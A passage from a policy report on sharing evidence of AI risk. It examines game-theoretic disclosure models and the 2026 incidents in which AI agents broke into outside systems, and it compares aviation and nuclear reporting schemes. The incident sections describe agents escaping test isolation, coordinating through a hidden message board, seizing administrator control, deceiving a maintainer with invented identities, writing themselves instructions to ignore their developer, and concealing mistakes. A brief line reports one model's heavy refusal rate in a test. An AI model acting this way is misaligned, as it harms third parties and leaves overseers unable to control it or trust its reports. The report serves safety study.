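Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because the teams can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so when they see a rival's capability, they learn only how much risk they must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching a rival and respond if it stops holding back.

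Disclosing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when laboratories already expect one another to pace themselves, have time to respond to a breach, and cannot win everything with a tiny lead. Without that expectation, news that two laboratories are level could start the race that disclosure was meant to prevent. It may be safer for laboratories to agree on a pace before they compare capabilities. An evaluator could also report only whether each laboratory was keeping to that pace, without revealing who was ahead. None of the three papers models either arrangement.

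Seeing a rival's precautions has mixed effects too, which Barrett and Dannenberg's game can illustrate if chips stand for precautions. Suppose the threshold is 150, nine students have already bought their chips, and the tenth knows their total:

- If they have bought between 130 and 149, she can complete the target for at most €11 and avoid losing €15, so she buys.
- If they have bought fewer than 130, even her 20 chips would not be enough, so she keeps her money.
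- If they have bought 150 or more, the group is already safe, and she keeps her money again.

A laboratory that learned of its rivals' precautions could likewise take more precautions itself, give up, or leave the work to them. The table summarizes what the models and experiments suggest about sharing each kind of information.

| Information shared | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the hazard | Encourages restraint if actors learn that the danger is large enough to be worth avoiding, and discourages it if they learn the opposite. Changes little if they would have made the same choice anyway. | Experiments by Milinski and colleagues and Barrett and Dannenberg; Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing |
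| Place of the threshold | Can make cooperation possible, but only if the remaining uncertainty is small relative to the loss. False reassurance can undo the benefit. | Experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg and Hurlstone and colleagues; the costly-information model of Fernández Domingos and colleagues |
| Rivals' capabilities | Can calm a race if actors are far apart and intensify it if they are level. Helps actors sustain pacing if they can see and answer a breach. | Race models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing |
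| Rivals' precautions | Encourages an actor whose own precautions would complete what the group needs. Discourages one who sees that the group is already safe or cannot succeed. | Calculated from the game of Barrett and Dannenberg, with a known threshold |

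## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test

In 2026, AI agents belonging to at least four companies got into outside computer systems without permission. Some were taking security tests, for which developers switch off certain safeguards to measure how well a model can hack. Others were doing ordinary research tasks and tried to get around a website's restrictions. Many of the incidents left dated records of who knew what, so they can be used to test whether dispersed actors notice a danger and act on it.

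The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts and on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October. A dash marks a point that remains uncertain.

| Whose agents, and what they targeted | Happened | Developer or tester knew | Disclosed | Who noticed first | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | The victim | 10 days |
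| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 24 September | Apparently OpenAI | 98 days |
| Possibly OpenAI: US Education Department website (attempt failed) | 17 June | – | 25 September | Outside researchers | 100 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own search | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic: a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | 7 to 8 months |
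| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip website | 18 July | – | 9 October | – | 83 days |
| Meta: one company | – | – | 5 August | – | – |
| Google: three companies | May | – | 18 September | – (disclosed after a newspaper's inquiry) | 110 to 140 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models under test at the UK AI Security Institute: people and organisations online | 25–28 July | 28 July | By early September | The institute's own monitoring | Under 7 weeks |
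| Agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs: the research group Epoch AI's website | October | – | – | – (the target published a report) | – |

Where the dates allow a comparison, most of the delay between an incident and its disclosure came before anyone noticed the incident. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its earliest April case and six more to publish it. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face incident a day after it made the link.

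The Medicare case is less clear. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later and said the company had taken too long. Google may have learned of its cases late or kept quiet about them. The table includes only disclosed cases, so it can't show how often companies found incidents and didn't disclose them.

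Victims were poor at detecting the incidents themselves. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the US Education Department heard about the attempt to hack its website from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour.

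In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Transluce searched the public records of a web security service and found traces of agents from at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It could link only some of this activity to OpenAI. Although OpenAI had complete logs, it reportedly did not know about its agents' activity on US government sites until Transluce found it from partial evidence (The Indian Express, *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*).

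### Three warnings inside one company

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes milder versions of the same behaviour in the two months before it. On 8 May, an agent that could not open a linked file tried to reach the internet through an internal software store, and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes in the store. Staff then had three chances to see what was happening:

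1. **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
2. **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
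3. **On 5 July**, responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about.

OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face.

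The facts were scattered among teams, as they had been among organisations in the accidents that Turner studied, but that can't be the whole explanation. The responders on 27 June could see the message board and the network activity, which were enough to show, without combining them with other evidence, that the agents were doing something they shouldn't. The responders seem to have treated it as a nuisance within a test, much as the students in the smoke experiment mistook smoke for steam. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

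The last step did depend on pooling evidence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July a separate alarm led OpenAI to investigate its tests, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's software store.

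Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half the proof, and they put it together on the day they compared details. If they had exchanged only their conclusions, Hugging Face would have reported an attack by an unknown agent, and OpenAI would have reported a test that had gone wrong.

### One contractor, several laboratories

Many of the other cases involve the same contractor, Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for leading laboratories. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces Anthropic's first three cases to test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one test, the fictional company that the model had to attack had the same name as a real website.

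The Associated Press reports that Irregular also ran the tests in Meta's and Google's cases. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the test with the unfortunate name affected "a few of our customers", but does not name them.

Irregular may also have run a test for OpenAI. Hexnode, a software company, describes an OpenAI disclosure in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The resemblance is close, but it does not establish that Irregular ran the test. Three other cases had different origins: OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, the UK institute ran its own, and Trajectory Labs was the evaluator in Epoch AI's case.

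Irregular says that every later disclosure concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. The other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic counted three scenarios for its three cases. Google's model got into three companies, while Irregular describes one real website and, in one instance, a second with a similar name. The common cause was probably broader than one badly chosen name. Models had live internet access in tests that somebody believed were isolated, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran.

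Irregular ran similar tests for several customers, so it was better placed than any of them to see a pattern. It was in the position of the single insurer in the earlier example, with evidence from every laboratory. Yet neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, about three months after Anthropic's earliest case and about two months after Google's.

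Part of the reason is that the cases were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across one. Irregular adds that ordinary security software helps little, since a hacking test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack.

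Combining the laboratories' transcripts would not have revealed the problem unless somebody also searched them, and once somebody did, a single transcript was enough to reveal it. The odd log entries in the five laboratories, by contrast, mean little until someone combines them.

After Anthropic's discovery, Irregular withdrew the scenario, went through its logs, found that other customers had the same problem and made sure the victims heard about it. It could have described the whole pattern publicly, but it waited until the customers concerned had made their statements, out of respect for their own processes. The public therefore learned of the pattern one company at a time, from Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's statement. Irregular does not say when it told each customer.

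### Searches that began with someone else's news

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three cases the next day. The evidence of the earliest case had been in its files since April, but Anthropic now knew what to look for and had a reason to think it might be there.

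This is better than the free-riding in the simplest models of shared search. One company's bad news led a rival to search more and publish what it found, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do the same. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also checked its sites after agents turned up on other wikis. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents.

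ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that Anthropic used AI agents for its first search of the transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, including the January case, in August while preparing files for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The outside review therefore helped before it had properly started. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) dates the disclosure of the January case to 9 September.

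If a search can miss incidents, finding none is weaker evidence that none occurred. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of having had one such incident, and its search would find it three times out of four. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 20% chance that the incident occurred. Anthropic's first search did find three of the four cases now known, but four cases are far too few to measure how reliable such searches are. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

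OpenAI's search has also been slow, but because of the volume of its logs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had petabytes of agent logs and was working through them by severity. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The earliest dated from October 2025, about eleven months before.

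Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases remain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Digital Trends. That figure includes routine internal tests in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour, so it is not a count of break-ins.

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies responsible. The main independent check at OpenAI, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was the work of three people who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

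### Pauses that each company set for itself

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. In August it also paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI used it to improve the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

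In September, a model used a configuration error during training to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it restarted on 1 October after 11 days. The company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

This time OpenAI changed the conditions of training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred frontier models from the internet during training. The models now work in an offline imitation of the web, with stored pages and their own search index. They therefore lose practice on the live internet, which helps agents improve. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI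 also introduced a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations in July and later resumed testing under new security rules. TecnoAndroid reports that the company moved to offline training in early October, before OpenAI announced its own change. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to a warning.

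By the start of December, OpenAI had been training again for two months, with tighter containment and no general halt. Its two pauses had totaled about 25 days. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that stopping had hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this difficulty, because a firm in the model is less willing to hold back when it can't see what its rival is doing.

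The pauses show that a leading company will give up some speed even when no law requires it. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, because its agents had attacked another company, the attack was public, and governments were asking questions. It might not pause for a danger that only its own engineers had seen. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end each pause, and neither pause bound its competitors.

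### How the four premises fared

The incidents best supported the first premise of Shah's optimistic argument, that problems appear in a weak form before a catastrophic one. Over 64 days, agents at OpenAI went from a failed attempt to reach the internet to exchanging notes, then taking over an internal system, and then attacking another company. Each stage was visible in the logs. The worst result was a serious intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company survived.

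People disagree, though, about which problem the incidents were a mild case of. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic precautions would have prevented several of them. Anthropic considered its first three closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. If that is right, the incidents were mostly a warning about careless testing.

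The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more concerned. Its *Incident Report* describes an agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Neither reading is relevant to the case that most worried Shah's critics, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed.

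The premise that somebody will see the problem held only in a weak sense. An OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but the company did not act on this. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April cases for months before anybody read them. Shah expected concealment to prompt an investigation, but outside events, such as a victim's announcement, a rival's disclosure or a newspaper's questions, prompted most of these investigations. AISI was an exception. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour, though they caught it through general monitoring that was not designed to watch the test.

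Nobody wanted these incidents, as the third premise requires. They happened because developers and evaluators had each accepted a small risk for the sensible purpose of learning what the models could do. Realistic tests with fewer safeguards were the best way to find out. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's O-rings had made a similar mistake, although they had seen the damage accumulate.

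The record is most mixed on the premise that people can act in time. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used, but the agents found others within a day or two. Its August improvements did not prevent the September escape. Detection had improved a good deal in those two months, however. By September OpenAI had a monitoring model watching the training, and it caught the escape, so the company did not have to wait for a victim to complain.

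The improvement did not reach everyone. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October in which agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents obtained no private data. Anthropic had warned more than two months earlier that evaluation contractors needed the same monitoring and security as the laboratories themselves. All these organisations could learn slowly because none of the mistakes was irreversible.

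### Dangers that leave no victim to complain

A break-in is much easier to notice than a slow-onset risk because it happens on a particular day, leaves records on two sets of computers and harms someone who has good reason to object. Hugging Face, the victim of such a break-in, was the first to publish, on 16 July, followed by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI would still have had its own alarm on 19 July, but it would have been slower to learn what its agents had done outside its own systems, and Anthropic might have had no reason to start searching when it did.

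Some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September are closer to the fault in the five laboratories. While training the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found attempts to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI identified 27 summaries containing such instructions. These incidents cost no one outside OpenAI anything, so no outsider could have reported them. The public knows about them only because OpenAI looked for them and chose to publish what it found.

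Another laboratory's models could have the same fault without an outside party like Hugging Face to report it. The laboratory would have to search its own records for behaviour that had not yet harmed anyone, and then decide to tell competitors who had not asked. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to detect this way, because each system in the records would be doing what its owner wanted.

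## Ways to bring the evidence together

A laboratory that checks its logs and finds weak signs of a fault could tell its rivals, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the public, but any of them might use the information against it. A scheme for pooling this evidence has to make reporting safer for laboratories than staying silent, and someone then has to interpret the reports. The scheme's designers face five choices, each related to a failure described earlier.

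| Choice | Failure it has to deal with |
|---|---|
| What members report | Alarms alone lose most of the weak evidence that builds up before them, and bad results without clean ones exaggerate the danger |
| Who receives the reports | Rivals can exploit a full account of a fault, and regulators can punish it |
| What protection reporters get | A laboratory may avoid searching its logs because a court could later demand what it finds |
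| Who combines the reports | Irregular had evidence from several laboratories, but did not search it for a common problem until Anthropic found one |
| Who sees the result | Laboratories that see only that their rivals carry on may copy them, and those that learn they are level with a rival may race harder |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts reporting systems by seven features that largely overlap with those above, and adds the system's purpose and how strictly an authority enforces it. Aviation and nuclear power show how these choices work in practice. Each industry set up its reporting scheme after an accident that another operator had narrowly avoided.

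### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and only just cleared the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has worked in much the same way since:

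1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of something unsafe, which may be their own mistake.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read it, and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes anonymous accounts in a database and a newsletter.

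FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it still waives the fine or suspension as long as the person reported within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

People in aviation now file about 100,000 reports a year, so the scheme does get them to disclose small mistakes. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, but aircraft, training and warning equipment had also improved. Within weeks of the TWA crash, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity alarms. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport could mean more danger there or just more people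 writing in.

Collecting near misses isn't enough, as the end of that safe period shows. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of 15,214 times in just over three years that a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but didn't move the helicopter route.

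An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would have less to offer the people who might report to it. The FAA can promise not to take away a pilot's licence. An AI engineer needs protection from her employer, which may itself want protection from customers' lawyers, so one agency's promise would not be enough. Pilots also know when they have nearly crashed, whereas an engineer looking at a few odd log entries can't tell whether they were a near miss or a logging error.

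### Peer review among nuclear operators

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. Nobody passed the warning to the operators of Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, the Three Mile Island operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

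That December, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to all its members. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies also spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives at a meeting, where each learns how the others have done.

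The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut them all down. Under American law, if the cost of an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, the operators of all the other plants must also contribute more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, much as Trout proposes for AI.

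In 1980 the typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s the typical number was below one a year, and plants were producing a much larger share of the electricity they were capable of producing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

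INPO has also depended on the regulator's power. For years it warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, which helped force out the company's leaders.

INPO also failed to catch one of the industry's best-known slow dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and rust had been clogging filters inside the building, but neither INPO's reviewers nor the government's inspectors had recognised the problem.

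AI laboratories lack most of the conditions that kept nuclear companies cooperating through INPO. Those companies ran similar reactors and mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by helping one another. AI laboratories compete for the same customers, and no law makes one pay for another's catastrophe. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar obstacle when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, because oil companies compete and guard their technology.

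### What AI companies have to report

As of December 2026, AI companies have several separate channels for reporting problems and no body that combines what arrives through them.

| Channel | What it covers | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
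| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
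| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None made public | Other member companies |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Cases that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases | The public |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, following either the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic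 risk.

California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). The faulty agents in the five laboratories would probably not meet it either. They mislead their developers about tests, but a laboratory with a few odd entries could honestly conclude that these showed no material increase in the chance of catastrophe. Each laboratory would judge only its own evidence, and none of the five findings would be reported under the law.

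Another part of SB 53 is better suited to slow-onset risks. The largest developers must send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The same office could compare these summaries and notice a shared problem. But the developers choose what to assess and how to describe it, and they don't have to include a fault that none of them considers catastrophic.

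Under the European code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the time runs from when the company becomes aware, so it never starts for a company that does not look. OpenAI did notify European authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

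### What the companies share by choice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the agreement covers information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It also says the details of how members use the agreement are unclear.

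Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of theirs. American officials estimate that distillation costs the industry billions of dollars a year. The companies can therefore pool evidence quickly when an outsider threatens their sales. This doesn't show that they would tell rivals about faults in their own products, and the 2026 incidents mostly reached other laboratories through public statements.

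OpenAI published its framework on 16 September 2026. Under it, any employee can flag a case of misalignment, and safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to disclose it. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it had several cases to report together. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered the cases it released with the framework. OpenAI had known about some since 25 May, 114 days before the release, and about the most recent for 38 days.

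The new deadlines would shorten such waits considerably, but only for simple cases. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, have no fixed timetable (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)).

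OpenAI also warns that its reports describe individual cases and do not show how often models misbehave. Another laboratory can usefully read one and search its own logs for the same behaviour, but it can't combine the reports with its own figures to tell whether the behaviour is becoming more common. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that OpenAI hopes others will adopt similar standards and is working on ways to report incidents to the American government.

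### Chinese laboratories and the channel between governments

Chinese laboratories report mainly to the state. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give most companies four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities, but do not necessarily require them to tell the public. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many of the laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. One Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would go through state databases.

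Some evidence does become public, though managers and officials still decide what to release. Technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 describe agents cheating and trying to break out of test environments. The Indian Express names Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed incidents, though months late.

At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for their governments to alert each other to AI incidents. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of those talks, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals to limit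 a capability as a trap.

By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Two days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen (24 Chasa's *Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“, САЩ са силни, Китай също е силен*). Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet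 Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, and California's reports go to a state office. The US government could therefore have less information to pass on than the Chinese government, even though American laboratories tell the public more.

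A hotline is poorly suited to sharing weak evidence. Neither government is likely to call the other about a few odd log entries, and a rival might read such a call as an admission or a trick. The regular talks that the summit also established may be better suited to risks that develop slowly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. If the two countries ran comparable tests, they could at least compare results without disclosing any incident.

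### Evidence that companies would not volunteer

Through all these channels, outsiders learn only what a company has found and has chosen or been required to report. Outsiders who work inside the company can learn more. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026, made embedded evaluators the first of its three steps. Anthropic committed to that step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

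An embedded evaluator can read logs that the company has not selected and ask staff what they left out of a report. Expecting a visit can also lead a company to find problems itself, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR. An evaluator that worked in all five laboratories could recognise the fault they share, but only if its contracts let it use what it learned in one laboratory in the others. Irregular left its customers to announce their shared problem one by one, which suggests settling these terms in advance.

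Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and possibly for money. There are also few of them. A team as small as the one METR sent to OpenAI could examine one incident, but could hardly look for a faint trend across all of a company's logs.

Laboratories can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic also found that models from both companies agreed too readily with users, which neither company could have established by testing only its own models.

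Cross-testing makes findings more independent, because a fault that one laboratory's tests miss may show up in another's. But a rival that sends questions to a finished model won't see what the model did during training or in internal use, where OpenAI found most of its six cases. Each laboratory also has to trust a competitor with the results.

When a company hides what it knows, outsiders may depend on an employee for the evidence. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who tell their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In the EU, whistleblower law has covered breaches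 of the AI Act since August 2026.

Company rules can both support and restrict disclosure. Fried and Sabin report that an OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if investigators disagree. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* counts leaks to the media as misconduct.

These protections suit someone who knows of a serious danger that her employer is concealing. They do much less for the engineer with a few odd entries. She may not work on safety, she can't point to a specific and substantial danger, and her evidence has a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2, so few people in her position would risk their careers to report it. A pilot can send equally weak evidence to NASA without risk, and gains some protection by doing so.

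### Reporting weak signs before an incident

GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data, which matters for risks that emerge slowly because investigators need past logs to find a trend. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

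Reports of near misses would cover the Hugging Face attack and the milder events before it, but they might not cover the faulty agents, because a false test report that harms nobody may not look like a near miss. Laboratories would have to report how often such faults happen, whether or not any single case seems important.

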